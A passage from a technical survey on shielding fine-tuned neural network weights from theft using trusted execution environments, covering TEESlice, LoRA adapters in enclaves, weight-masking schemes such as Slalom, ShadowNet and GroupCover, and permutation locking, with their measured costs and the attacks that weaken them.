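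The numbers are less certain to apply to language models. The five defences were tested against this attack only on image classifiers with four to 100 categories. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on BART, a language model, using three text-classification tasks, but there they compared only TEESlice with the two baselines. Li and colleagues later presented results for "large language models", but these came from vision transformers, which classify images, and the team measured accuracy and overhead without running an attack.

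A text generator might be easier to steal than a classifier, because one answer supplies hundreds of tokens to train on instead of a single label. It might also be harder, because errors from a few badly matched layers in the surrogate could build up over a long answer. The benchmark does not show which is true, but it does give designers of language-model partitions a good reason to test against an attacker who starts from the public model.

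### Whether private information spreads through every layer

Zhang and colleagues argue that training before partitioning leaves private information in every layer. If so, layers at either end of the network should leak it. Experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fit this prediction. Protection fell short of the baseline both when only the earliest layers were exposed and when only the last ones were. Because the baseline is noisy, these cases, in which nearly all layers were hidden, are weaker evidence than the main results.

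eNNclave, one of the designs excluded from the benchmark, offers a more direct test. It keeps the last layer in the TEE and replaces all the earlier layers with public ones. If fine-tuning had stored everything useful in the last layer, this replacement would have cost almost nothing. When Zhang and colleagues measured it, accuracy fell by 34% on average. The earlier layers must therefore have learned something from the private data that the task depends on, and a conventional partition hands that to the accelerator.

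Private training changes weights throughout a network, but only some of the changes are useful to an attacker, and which ones are useful differs from model to model. Sun and colleagues could leave about 92% of one network's weights exposed without noticeably helping their attacker, and on UTKFace the early layers of both ResNets revealed little. A firm can avoid having to identify the useful changes by offloading only public weights, as eNNclave does. It then has to recover the lost accuracy by training a private component small enough to run inside the TEE.

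## Training a small private part on top of a public model

In the selective designs above, a firm trains its whole model on private data and then looks for the weights worth hiding. It could instead choose the split before training. The firm downloads a public model, freezes its weights, and attaches a small set of new ones. It trains only the new weights on its private data and keeps all of them in the TEE. The accelerator gets the frozen weights, which an attacker could have downloaded anyway.

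Zhang and colleagues call this *partition before training*. Private training never changes the offloaded weights, so the private change Δ is zero for each of them. An attacker who copies those weights into the public model, as in the substitute-model attack, gets only the public model back.

This approach works only if the small private part can learn the task and the data passing between it and the public model does not reveal the private part.

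### Private layers at the end of the network

In *eNNclave*, Schlögl and Böhme (2020) put the private part at the end of the network. In their main example, they took the convolutional layers of VGG16 from a public model, froze them, trained new final layers and ran those in an SGX enclave. The uses they had in mind included a face-recognition login for company laptops, where someone who steals a laptop should not be able to extract employees' faces from the model. They also had in mind a spam filter that runs on the customer's own machine, which keeps both the customer's email and the vendor's classifier private.

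The boundary in this design is easy to defend. Data cross it once on the way in, and only the answer comes out. The attacker can read the numbers going in, but could also calculate them from the photograph and the public layers, so watching the boundary reveals no more than using the app does. (An attacker who feeds the enclave invented numbers, which no real photograph would produce, has somewhat more freedom than an ordinary user.)

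The drawback is that only the final layers can learn the private task. If the frozen layers discard a detail that the task depends on, the final layers cannot recover it. Schlögl and Böhme nevertheless reported accuracy close to that of a model with every layer trained, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a 34% loss in accuracy.

The two tests differed in ways that could explain this. Schlögl and Böhme's VGG16 example has three private layers of weights, while Zhang and colleagues put only the last layer in the TEE. For recognising indoor scenes, Schlögl and Böhme also tried a public model trained on photographs of places, which is about as close to the private task as a public model is likely to get.

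*Gecko* (2026) applies the same principle but uses encryption instead of a TEE. The user runs the frozen public network, encrypts features from several depths of it and sends them to the firm's server, which computes the private predictor on the encrypted data. These features give the predictor more information than the last layer alone would, but the private part still can't change what the public layers compute.

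### How TEESlice trains its private slices

Zhang and colleagues' proposed design, TEESlice, spreads the private part through the network. Its *backbone* is a public ResNet18. A *private slice* is a small trained block that takes the output of one backbone layer and adds its own output to the input of a later one. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it connects to. Because slices can sit at many depths, they can correct the public features along the way.

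Training starts with more slices than the TEE can hold, one for every pair of backbone layers less than three apart. The network multiplies each slice's output by an importance score α. Training adjusts the slices and their scores together, using a loss that penalises both wrong predictions and complexity, so a slice that contributes little ends up with a small α. This procedure comes from NetTailor, an earlier training method that was not designed for security and keeps many slices.

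TEESlice then removes slices as follows:

1. Delete every slice whose α is below a starting threshold.
2. Measure the accuracy of what remains.
3. If the accuracy is above the tolerance, save the model and delete the few slices with the smallest α.
4. Retrain, then go back to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over.

The tolerance is

ACC_tol = (1 − δ) × ACC_vic

where ACC_vic is the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model and δ is 1%. If the ordinary model gets 80% of images right, pruning continues as long as the hybrid of backbone and slices gets more than 79.2%. When the accuracy is too low, the algorithm skips the deletion and only retrains. At the end it returns the last model it saved. Zhang and colleagues gave half of the victim's training time to the first stage and half to pruning, so the whole procedure takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

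Unlike TensorShield's search, this one never has to simulate a theft, because every private weight goes into the TEE no matter how many slices remain. The number of slices therefore affects only speed and accuracy.

### One inference with masked data

In the finished system, the TEE runs the slices and the backbone's activation functions, and the graphics card runs the backbone's linear and convolutional layers. For each of those layers, the TEE rounds the activations to 8-bit numbers, adds a random mask and sends the result to the card, which multiplies it by the public weights. The TEE then subtracts the product of the mask and the weights, which the TEE or the firm calculated in advance, applies the activation function and adds the output of any slices. The TEE can check that the card multiplied correctly with a quick randomised test, Freivalds' algorithm.

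TEESlice masks the data it sends to the public weights because, once the first private slice has contributed, the activations depend on private weights too. An attacker who could read the activations before and after each slice would have its inputs and outputs, and could solve for its weights. eNNclave does not need masks because nothing returns to the accelerator after the private layers. TEESlice passes data between the private slices and the accelerator throughout the network, so its security depends on the masks as well as on the choice of weights.

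### Attacks on TEESlice

If the masks work, the attacker is left with weights they already had, numbers that look random and the app's answers. They may also learn the positions of the slices, which pruning chose using private data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this arrangement. Knowing it doesn't seem to help much. In 12 of the 20 cases that Li and colleagues report in the journal version, a surrogate built from a plain ResNet18 was more accurate than one that copied the slices' positions and structure.

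The surrogate reached 10.90% against TEESlice on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, below the black-box baseline of 15.41%. Surrogates averaged 1.32 times the black-box baseline over all 20 cases, compared with 3.85 times for the best older defence. Membership inference was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also raised the query limit, up to 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100, and found no significant difference between attacks on TEESlice and attacks on a fully shielded model (p = 0.81). A test like this can miss a small leak. The stronger reason to trust the design is that the offloaded weights have never been trained on private data.

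Against TEESlice, stolen copies of the language model BART averaged 55.49% on three text-classification tasks, compared with 56.05% under full shielding and 81.46% with all weights exposed. On one of those tasks, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, the copy scored 50.92% under both TEESlice and full shielding. Guessing would score about the same, so this attacker probably had too few queries to learn the task at all.

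### The tenfold saving and the accuracy it costs

The table gives Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results for all five victim models. Speeds are in images per second, measured on a desktop computer with SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card.

| Victim model | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, TEESlice | Share of computation in TEE | Speed, whole model in TEE | Speed, TEESlice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
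| AlexNet | 56.46% | 61.96% | 12.48% | 6.56 | 47.36 |
| ResNet18 | 79.94% | 76.79% | 5.33% | 7.67 | 46.63 |
| ResNet34 | 81.00% | 76.53% | 2.56% | 3.74 | 40.42 |
| VGG16 | 73.03% | 73.11% | 0.47% | 1.55 | 58.69 |
| VGG19 | 71.38% | 73.15% | 0.37% | 1.27 | 51.99 |

TEESlice uses ResNet18 as the backbone in every row. The VGG16 row therefore compares an ordinary VGG16 with a ResNet18 that has slices attached, and accuracy rises in the AlexNet row because ResNet18 is a better network than AlexNet. In the ResNet18 row, which is the fairest comparison, the private model loses about three percentage points of accuracy.

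Both versions of the paper conclude that TEESlice does not reduce accuracy. They report an average relative loss of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, and a statistical test that found no significant difference (p = 0.75). But the average combines losses on the ResNets with small gains on the VGG networks. In five of the 20 cases, all of them ResNets, the final accuracy was lower than the 1% tolerance for pruning should have allowed. The reason is unclear, but the algorithm may have checked accuracy on different images from those in the final test.

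TEESlice left an average of 4.95% of the computation in the TEE across the 12 main cases, and 3.44% across all 20. Over the same 20 cases, the older partitions needed 82% to 97% to reduce theft to the baseline, which is 24 to 28 times as much as TEESlice. The claimed reduction of more than ten times therefore, if anything, understates the difference for theft. It overstates the difference for membership inference, because shielding from the last layer backwards needed only about 21%, or six times as much as TEESlice. The comparison doesn't include TensorShield, which came later.

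The very low shares for the VGG networks call for some caution, because a likely reason for them is how they were calculated. Li and colleagues divided the slices' computation by that of the original victim, and a VGG network does far more arithmetic than a ResNet18. They suggest that deeper models need proportionally fewer slices, but the backbone is the same each time.

The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in computation. For ResNet18, TEESlice was 6 to 8.5 times as fast as running everything in the enclave, depending on the dataset, and four to six times slower than the unprotected graphics card. VGG accounts for much of the paper's average speedups, which are 18 times for three networks and 23 for five. About 40% of the running time went to the slices, 36% to moving data, 21% to the backbone's activation functions and under 3% to the graphics card.

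Much of this advantage may also come from the limits of an old enclave. Li and colleagues ran ResNet18 unprotected on the computer's ordinary processor at 79.54 images per second, ten times its speed inside SGX and faster than any TEESlice version of ResNet18. They attribute the gap to the enclave's restricted memory and processor cores. A newer TEE without those restrictions might run a network this small fast enough that splitting it would bring little benefit.

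### Low-rank adapters as the private part

For transformers, a widely used training method already produces a small private part. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes

Y = X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B

The number of columns in A, which is also the number of rows in B, is the *rank*. (Implementations usually multiply AB by a fixed scale as well.) Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 8. Then A and B have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 in total. W has about 16.8 million, which is 256 times as many.

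The layer can be split according to the right-hand side of the formula, with the accelerator computing XW and the TEE computing (XA)B. For 128 tokens, the accelerator does about 2.1 billion multiplications and the TEE about 8.4 million. The TEE multiplies X by A first because AB is the same size as W, so multiplying X by AB would take as many multiplications as XW.

A firm running a model on its own servers can add the adapter AB to the public weights W once, and then needn't handle the adapter separately. On someone else's device, this would expose the adapter, since an attacker could subtract W from the merged weights to recover AB. Subtracting the public layer's output from the merged layer's output would likewise isolate the adapter's contribution. Nayan and colleagues consider adapters especially vulnerable to an attacker who can watch intermediate activations, partly because their contribution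 is linearly separable from the rest.

A small adapter can be worth stealing because the public model may perform much worse without it. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, trained rank-16 adapters on 3,000 customer dialogues and measured how often a model recorded every detail of a hotel or restaurant request correctly. The adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model raised the score from 17% to 65.75%.

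Li and colleagues adapted TEESlice to LoRA by treating each adapter as a slice. They found the importance scores α hard to train in a large transformer, so they ranked adapters by the sum of the absolute values of their weights. They then removed the adapters with the smallest sums and retrained, under the same 1% tolerance.

They tried this on four vision transformers, starting with 24 or 48 adapters of rank 4. The remaining adapters accounted for 0.089% of the model's computation on average. On CIFAR-100, the hardest of the three tasks, the largest drop in accuracy was from 92.28% to 91.50%. (The caption of the results table names the two models in the wrong order, but the computation figures show which is which.) These accuracy results are good, but the 0.089% covers only the adapters, not the activation functions or any attention that the TEE would also have to compute.

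Attention is a problem for the masks too. It multiplies one set of activations by another, so the TEE can't work out a mask's effect in advance, as it can with fixed weights. Li and colleagues propose replacing some of the attention with a simpler form that multiplies activations only by trained weights. During training, each layer's output is

β × (ordinary attention) + (1 − β) × (simpler attention)

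and the loss includes the sum of the β values, which encourages the network to rely on the simpler form. Layers that end up with a small β switch to it entirely, and the graphics card can then run them on masked data.

The simpler form has new weights, which are trained on the loss for the private task. If that training uses private data, sending the weights to the graphics card would break the design's rule that nothing outside the TEE has been trained on private data. A firm could avoid this by training the simpler form on public data and then freezing it, though it might then fit the private task less well.

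### Visiting the TEE at every layer

LoRATEE, a 2025 system by Lin and colleagues, is designed for servers that run one public base model for many customers, each with their own adapter. Li, Ma and Yan describe it as keeping the adapters in a TEE while an untrusted graphics card computes the base model's linear layers.

Li, Ma and Yan avoided the split by running the base model and adapter together in a single TDX virtual machine. With the 8-billion-parameter model, an average reply took 15.1 seconds on the processor and 0.41 seconds on an Nvidia H20, a graphics card with its own protection. LoRATEE's arrangement therefore makes most sense for cards that lack this protection.

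Splitting off the adapters reduces the TEE's arithmetic far more than it reduces the traffic. In the 4,096-wide layer above, 128 tokens come to 524,288 numbers, which have to enter the TEE whatever the adapter's rank, and the same amount comes out. The TEE therefore does about eight multiplications for every number that crosses the boundary, compared with about 2,000 for the full matrix W. As a result, moving data in and out can easily take longer than the computation.

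Generating each token also takes many visits. Even the smallest model that Li, Ma and Yan tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, had seven adapters in each of its 28 blocks, or 196 in all, and a language model goes through every block for each token. Adapters with the same input can share a visit, as those for queries, keys and values do, but adapters in different blocks can't, because each block must finish before the next one starts.

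*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shields only some of the adapters to reduce this delay. It adds random noise during training and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward, to rank the adapters by their effect on model stealing. It places the most sensitive adapters in the TEE and the rest on the graphics card. It then prunes the shielded adapters, which shrinks their weights and the intermediate data they handle.

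Attackers' surrogate models reached about 39% accuracy against AegisGuard, the same as against a fully shielded model. Inference took a third to half as long as with earlier partitions, and the shielded part needed a quarter of the TEE memory.

Placing adapters on the graphics card gives up the main advantage of training the private part separately, because those adapters have learned from private data and a thief can read them exactly. Their usefulness to the thief depends on the ranking, so the firm is again trying to predict which private weights would be of little help to a thief. Even when the ranking is right for one attack, a thief with more queries or a better training method might need different adapters.

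LoRA is popular because a few small matrices can learn a task from modest amounts of data, and this could also help such a thief. An attacker who has the public model and some of the private adapters only needs to train the missing ones. The 39% result is evidence that this is hard under the conditions of the test, but, as with TensorShield, a firm would need to repeat the measurement for its own model.

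### Distant tasks and private backbones

A frozen backbone limits what the firm's model can learn. The insurance firm's records are mostly ordinary language, so a general language model has probably already learned most of what the task needs. The public features may be much less useful to a firm with an unusual kind of data, such as readings from its own machines. In Zhang and colleagues' test of eNNclave, a single private layer could not make up for the limits of the public features, even on ordinary photographs.

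Slices and adapters can make larger corrections, but only with more private computation or more private weights. With ResNet18, TEESlice kept 3.80% of the computation in the TEE for the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and 5.33% for the hundred of CIFAR-100, and still lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100. The number of private weights in a LoRA adapter grows in proportion to its rank, so an adapter of rank 64 in the 4,096-wide layer would have 524,288 weights, eight times as many as at rank 8. These experiments mostly use photographs and a backbone trained on photographs, so they don't show how large the private part would have to be for a task unlike anything in the public model's training data.

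A firm also has to plan for this design from the start. If it has already fine-tuned every layer of its model, moving some layers into a TEE still leaves fine-tuned weights, rather than public ones, in the layers outside. It has to go back to the public model and train a new private part.

The design does not protect a backbone that a company trained itself and wants to keep secret, because the backbone is the part that goes to the accelerator. *CoreGuard* (2024), a defence for the general abilities of language models, makes this objection to Zhang and colleagues' approach, describing it as effective mainly for traditional models built for a specific task. The base weights of a large language model may have cost its developer far more to produce than any adapter.

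*LoREnc* (2026) tries to extend adapters to this case. It removes some of the base model's parameters from the on-device version and distributes them, encrypted, with the adapters, so that only authorised users can restore the model's normal behaviour. A TEE or similar hardware protects the keys. The stated aim is practical resistance to known methods of recovering weights, including limited fine-tuning, rather than a formal guarantee. When the offloaded weights are secret, the defender has to show that an attacker can't repair or decode them, which is much harder than showing that they were already public.

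## Masking the weights given to an untrusted accelerator

A firm that has to send secret weights to the accelerator can mask them first, provided the TEE can recover the correct result from the accelerator's output with little computation. This approach grew out of Slalom's method for masking data, which TEESlice and most weight-masking systems also use.

### How Slalom hides the input

Take a single linear layer, Y = XW. Before the user's data arrive, the TEE generates a random matrix R of the same shape as X and computes RW. The layer then runs in three steps:

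1. The TEE sends X + R to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator returns (X + R)W, which equals XW + RW.
3. The TEE subtracts the stored RW, which leaves XW.

While the user waits, the TEE only adds and subtracts. Tramèr and Boneh use each R only once. An enclave has little memory, so they encrypt the precomputed products RW and keep them in ordinary memory or on disk.

R hides X completely only in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around. For example, if the TEE adds a random digit to a secret digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, the result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, whatever the secret was. In ordinary arithmetic, an unusually large sum suggests a large secret. Slalom therefore rounds inputs and weights to multiples of 1/256, turns them into integers and computes modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. The rounding lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%.

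The accelerator might also return a wrong answer. To detect this, the TEE uses Freivalds' check. It picks a secret random vector s, computes Ws in advance, and tests whether

Ys = X(Ws)

A correct Y always passes, while a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values from which the TEE draws each entry of s. For one token in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the test takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the product itself. Tramèr and Boneh ran the test twice per layer, with about a million possible values for each entry of s. At those settings, the chance that a wrong result goes undetected in a 50-layer network is less than one in 22 billion.

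Inference was 6 to 20 times as fast as running everything in the enclave when the enclave checked the accelerator's answers without hiding the input, and 4 to 11 times as fast when it also hid the input.

None of this hides W, because the accelerator needs the weights to compute (X + R)W.

### What a weight mask has to do

A weight mask replaces W with a disguised matrix W̃. Zhou and colleagues define it as a pair of operations, one that the TEE applies to the weights before releasing them and one that it applies to the accelerator's result. The pair is correct if

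recover(XW̃) = XW

for every input X. It is efficient if masking and recovery together cost far less than computing XW. Zhou and colleagues also require resistance to theft, and count an attack as successful if the surrogate's accuracy comes within five percentage points of the victim's. A designer can establish correctness and efficiency with algebra, but resistance to theft is much harder to prove.

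The obvious mask, a matrix N of independent random numbers, saves the TEE no multiplications. The accelerator receives W + N and returns XW + XN, so the TEE has to compute XN and subtract it. N is as large and dense as W. In the 4,096-wide layer, computing XN for 128 tokens takes 2.1 billion multiplications, as many as the TEE would need to compute XW without the accelerator.

Slalom avoids this problem because it has both R and W before the user's data arrive, so it can compute RW in advance. XN depends on the user's data, so the TEE cannot compute it in advance. A practical weight mask therefore needs some structure that lets the TEE undo its effect with little computation, and an attacker may be able to exploit the same structure.

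### Four cheap masks

A *sparse mask* changes only a few weights. The accelerator receives W + S, where S is mostly zeros, and the TEE subtracts XS from the result. *NNSplitter* (2023) chooses the changes to ruin the exposed model's accuracy. They affect about 0.002% of the weights, or roughly 336 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The altered values stay within the original range so that they don't stand out by size. NNSplitter finds them by optimisation rather than by a simple ranking by gradients, which an attacker could repeat.

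The attacker can read every other weight, so the protection depends on the altered ones being hard to find. Keeping them within range may not be enough to hide them. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) cites a finding from the work on GroupCover, another masking system, that a layer's trained weights form a smooth curve when sorted, while altered weights form clusters that break it. An attacker who finds the clusters can retrain those weights and keep the rest.

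A *low-rank mask* changes every weight. The accelerator receives W + AB, where A and B are narrow matrices like those of a LoRA adapter, and the TEE subtracts (XA)B from the accelerator's output. *LoRO*, a 2025 system for language models, uses such a mask to address a statistical weakness that its designers found in earlier schemes. Each column of the mask is a combination of the few columns of A, so a rank-8 mask can change a column of 4,096 weights in only eight independent directions. The column's components in the other 4,088 directions stay the same, but the attacker first has to work out which directions those are.

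*Scaling* multiplies each column of the weight matrix W by a secret number. The accelerator receives WD, where D is a diagonal matrix of these numbers, and the TEE divides each column of the result by its factor. SOTER uses the simplest version, with one secret number μ for a whole layer, and changes μ periodically. This preserves the ratio between any two weights in the layer, so an attacker needs only μ to recover the exact weights.

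TSQP keeps secret the scale s that turns its 8-bit weights back into ordinary numbers. The TEE multiplies the accelerator's result by s, a step that any model stored this way would need somewhere. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes recovery as needing only s. The app therefore evidently runs on the weights that TSQP retrained to look less like the originals, and the TEE has nothing else to undo.

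SOTER and TSQP check the accelerator's work differently from Slalom. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes how SOTER's TEE stores ten test inputs with their correct outputs, mixes the inputs in random proportions and hides the mixture among the real data. Because the layer is linear, mixing the stored outputs in the same proportions gives the output the accelerator should return. Building every test from the same ten inputs is a weakness, and systems that reuse noise to hide data share it.

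The fourth mask, *column permutation*, shuffles the columns of W and needs no arithmetic to undo. It is the basis of permutation locking in transformers.

The table gives the TEE's work for m tokens and an n × n weight matrix. The last column applies the formulas to 128 tokens and the 4,096-wide layer, where computing XW takes 2.1 billion multiplications.

| Mask | Accelerator receives | Recovery in the TEE | Operations | Example count |
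|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse addition | W + S | Subtract XS | m × non-zero entries in S | 43,000, with 336 non-zero entries |
| Low-rank addition | W + AB | Subtract (XA)B | 2mn × rank | 8.4 million, at rank 8 |
| Scaling | WD | Divide each column by its factor | mn | 524,288 |
| Permutation | WΠ | Restore the column order | Copying only | None |

Running times don't follow these counts very closely. Zhou and colleagues timed each mask on a 768-wide layer of the language model BERT, with 768 tokens. Recovery took 0.87 milliseconds for scaling, 4.12 for permutation, 7.43 for a sparse mask and 9.51 for a mask of rank 4. Permutation involves no arithmetic, but it was slower than scaling because moving numbers in memory takes time. The graphics card's multiplication took about 0.24 milliseconds. The TEE side of the prototype ran in Python, so faster code might narrow the gap.

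### A worked example

Let X be the row (2, 1), and let W have the rows (3, 1) and (4, 2). The correct answer is XW = (10, 4). This example applies all four masks:

1. The TEE adds a sparse mask S with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). W becomes (3, 1) and (4, 3).
2. It adds a rank-1 mask AB, where A is the column (1, 2) and B is the row (2, 3). AB has the rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), so the total is (5, 4) and (8, 9).
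3. It multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 3, giving (10, 12) and (16, 27).
4. It swaps the columns. The accelerator receives W̃ with the rows (12, 10) and (27, 16).

The accelerator multiplies X by W̃ and returns (51, 36). The TEE swaps these back to (36, 51) and divides by 2 and 3, which gives (18, 17). To remove the rank-1 mask, it computes XA = 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, multiplies by B to get (8, 12), and subtracts this, which leaves (10, 5). It then subtracts XS = (0, 1) to get (10, 4).

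For clarity, the example sends X unmasked. In most real systems, the TEE first adds a random R to X, as Slalom does, so that the attacker can't collect matching inputs and outputs. But SOTER sends the accelerator the plain input.

### ShadowNet's shared random filters

*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) shows how to use random-looking additive masks and have the accelerator, instead of the TEE, compute their effect.

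In their example, a convolutional layer has 64 filters. ShadowNet generates 12 random filters of the same shape. It multiplies each real filter w by its own secret number λ and adds one of the random filters f, so that the accelerator receives

λw + f

It also sends the 12 random filters themselves and shuffles all 76 together. The accelerator applies every filter to the input without a record of which are which. To recover a real filter's output, the TEE subtracts the output of the matching f from the disguised filter's output and divides the result by λ.

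This is another form of low-rank mask, since 12 filters generate all the additions, except that ShadowNet gives the accelerator those filters and keeps secret only how it used them. For any disguised filter, the attacker has 75 candidates to subtract, and the right one leaves an exact multiple of the original. Trying them all takes almost no time, so the attacker mainly needs a way to recognise the right one, which a public model can provide.

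The ShadowNet paper proves that an attacker cannot distinguish between the sets of weights that could have produced the visible filters. It also conjectures that stealing the model would take about as many queries as stealing one that exposes only its outputs. But the proof treats all possible originals as equally likely, which is reasonable only if the attacker has no prior knowledge of the weights. If the firm fine-tuned a public model, originals close to the public weights are far more likely than others. The benchmark attack described earlier used this closeness to put ShadowNet's filters back in place.

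On a phone-class board, ShadowNet increased inference time on the processor by 61% for AlexNet and 221% for the image classifier ResNet-44. Much of the added time can come from protecting the data rather than the weights. For MobileNets, another image classifier, loading fresh data masks took about 200 of the 284 extra milliseconds.

### GroupCover's mixing within groups

*GroupCover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines columns of weights with one another, which none of the four lightweight masks does. It sorts a layer's weight vectors into groups, multiplies each group by its own secret random matrix, and then shuffles the result. Each vector the accelerator receives is a blend of all the vectors in one group, and the TEE unmixes the outputs with the inverse matrices.

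*GroupCover* reports protection comparable to full shielding, with 19% overhead over an unprotected model. However, *Game of Arrows*, by Wang and colleagues, classes GroupCover's workload as heavy because recovery takes about 1/k of the original multiplication when there are k groups. With four groups in the 4,096-wide layer, the TEE would do 537 million of the 2.1 billion multiplications.

These assessments probably differ in part because GroupCover was designed with convolutions in mind. A 3 × 3 filter does nine multiplications for each input channel at every position, while the unmixing is done only once per output. Relative to the original work, the same grouping therefore adds about one-ninth as much computation as it does in a transformer's linear layer.

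Mixing hides the individual vectors but doesn't change the space that each group spans. GroupCover also forms the groups according to the distances between vectors. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker with the public model could use the same distances to guess which vectors belong together. These distances would not help the attacker if the groups were chosen at random.

### ConvShatter's shared component

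In *MirageNet*, Zheng and colleagues propose ConvShatter, which is meant to give similar protection for less work. For each convolutional layer, it generates a few random filters, combines them using secret coefficients and subtracts the combination from every real filter. The accelerator receives the masked filters, the random filters and some decoys in shuffled order. ConvShatter also shuffles the input channels within each filter. The TEE combines the random filters' outputs once per layer and adds the result to each masked filter's output.

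Using one combination for the whole layer is efficient but leaks a good deal. If P is the combination, the accelerator receives filters w₁ and w₂ as w₁ − P and w₂ − P, and subtracting one from the other gives w₁ − w₂ exactly. Apart from the shuffling, an attacker can therefore compute the difference between every pair of real filters, and learning one filter would reveal the rest. The paper also gives a general formula in which each filter has its own coefficients, which would avoid this problem, but its algorithm and its efficient version both use the same coefficients for every filter.

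Zheng and colleagues tested these defences on small images, with an attacker who had up to 10% of the training data. The table shows the attacker's average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline.

| Defence | Multiple of black-box baseline |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 |
| Magnitude | 2.44 |
| SOTER | 2.25 |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | 1.14 |
| ConvShatter | 0.56 |

ConvShatter's score of 0.56 suggests that the attack failed to unmask the weights it started from, and that these were a worse starting point than the public model. The attacker could have ignored the disguised weights and trained a surrogate from the app's answers alone, which would have scored 1.00, so the lower score does not mean that ConvShatter protects a model better than full shielding. Zheng and colleagues do not report an attack that uses the differences between filters.

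ConvShatter ran at about 71% of the speed of the same pipeline without masks, compared with 56% for GroupCover. The ConvShatter paper appears to be unfinished, because its abstract still contains a note to replace the 16% saving with the actual value.

### One form for every cheap combination

Designers can also apply several of the four basic masks in succession. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved that every cheap combination of them, in any order and with any number of repetitions, comes down to

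W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S is sparse, L is low-rank, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. The worked example above already has this form.

The proof rearranges the masks using ordinary matrix algebra. Suppose a designer adds a low-rank mask and then scales the columns. Since

(W + L)D = WD + LD

and scaling can't raise the rank of L, the result is the scaled weights plus another low-rank mask. Shuffling has the same effect, and neither operation adds non-zero entries to a sparse mask. All the additions can therefore move to the end, leaving W multiplied by a string of scalings and shuffles.

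That string reduces to one scaling and one shuffle. Consecutive shuffles combine into one, as do consecutive scalings, and a shuffle followed by a scaling equals a scaling with reordered factors followed by the same shuffle. The additions also merge, because masks of ranks 2 and 3 add up to a mask of rank at most 5, and a sum of sparse masks has no more non-zero entries than the masks have in total. Applying the inverse of DΠ to the merged additions puts them back inside the bracket.

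Adding ten masks together therefore raises the rank and alters more entries, but provides no new kind of protection. With enough masks, the sum would become dense and the TEE would again do as much work as the accelerator. The theorem excludes such combinations because they no longer keep the TEE's computation small.

Zhou and colleagues fit seven published schemes into this form. Six of them, including NNSplitter, LoRO, SOTER and TSQP, each use only one of the four masks. The seventh, ArrowCloak, combines a low-rank mask with scaling and permutation. The comparison covers only the matrix operations, so it omits, for example, TSQP's retraining.

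They call the form a "security boundary", meaning the most general scheme that these masks can produce, not a proof that the scheme is secure. Each column of W is a vector with thousands of coordinates. Scaling changes the vector's length and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. A sparse mask alters only a few of its coordinates, and a low-rank mask moves it only within a small subspace. Much of the information about each column's direction therefore survives, and attackers use it to match the disguised columns with those of the public model.

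Zhou and colleagues propose mixing columns in pairs to disturb these directions cheaply. With secret numbers α and β, columns w₁ and w₂ become

w₁ + βw₂ and αw₁ + (1 + αβ)w₂

The TEE can undo this with a few operations per output, far fewer than GroupCover needs for large groups. In a second version, they also mix the rows of W and apply a matching change to X. Undoing the pairwise mixing took 11.61 milliseconds in the BERT test, somewhat longer than undoing any of the four basic masks. They tested the complete scheme only against their own attack on the older masks, and did not adapt that attack to look for mixed pairs. They do not claim that the scheme is secure in general.

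### Fixed and refreshed keys

A mask's key is the set of secrets that undo it, such as the scaling factors or the column order. NNSplitter and TSQP use one fixed key for each weight matrix, while SOTER, LoRO and ArrowCloak change theirs from time to time. The usual reason for changing keys is to stop an attacker from accumulating evidence about any one key.

Changing the key can help an attacker when the weight masks take little compute, because the weights underneath stay the same. Suppose the attacker records W + L₁ before a change of key and W + L₂ after it. Subtracting one from the other leaves L₁ − L₂. If each mask has rank 8, this difference has rank at most 16, and the attacker can use it to find the directions the masks occupy, which a single recording would not reveal. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more frequent changes can make a model easier to steal. They also outline, but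 do not test, an attack on a system that refreshes all four masks at once.

Refreshing the masks would be harmless if they were dense and uniformly random in modular arithmetic. Each recording would then look like fresh random numbers, and comparing any number of them would reveal nothing about W. Refreshing is also harmless for SOTER, but it achieves little because a new μ only rescales weights whose ratios the attacker already knows.

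A fixed key avoids giving the attacker several versions to compare, but it leaves one disguised copy on the device for as long as the app is installed. That copy may be enough for the attacker if it still shows the directions of the columns. The TEE does have to replace the random numbers that hide X for every input, because using the same R for two inputs would let the attacker subtract one message from the other and learn the difference between the inputs.

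## Locking transformers with secret permutations

When a mask shuffles the columns of a weight matrix, the TEE normally has to put each layer's output back in order. A transformer can avoid most of this work because a shuffle in one matrix can cancel a shuffle in the next. *Permutation locking* relies on this cancellation. The firm ships the weights in a secret order, and they work only if the TEE puts the data in a matching order.

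### Why the shuffles cancel

The length of each token's row is the hidden dimension d, which is 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Let x be one such row, and let π be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Then xπ contains the numbers of x in a new order, and πᵀW contains the rows of W in the same new order. Multiplying π by πᵀ gives the identity matrix, so

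(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

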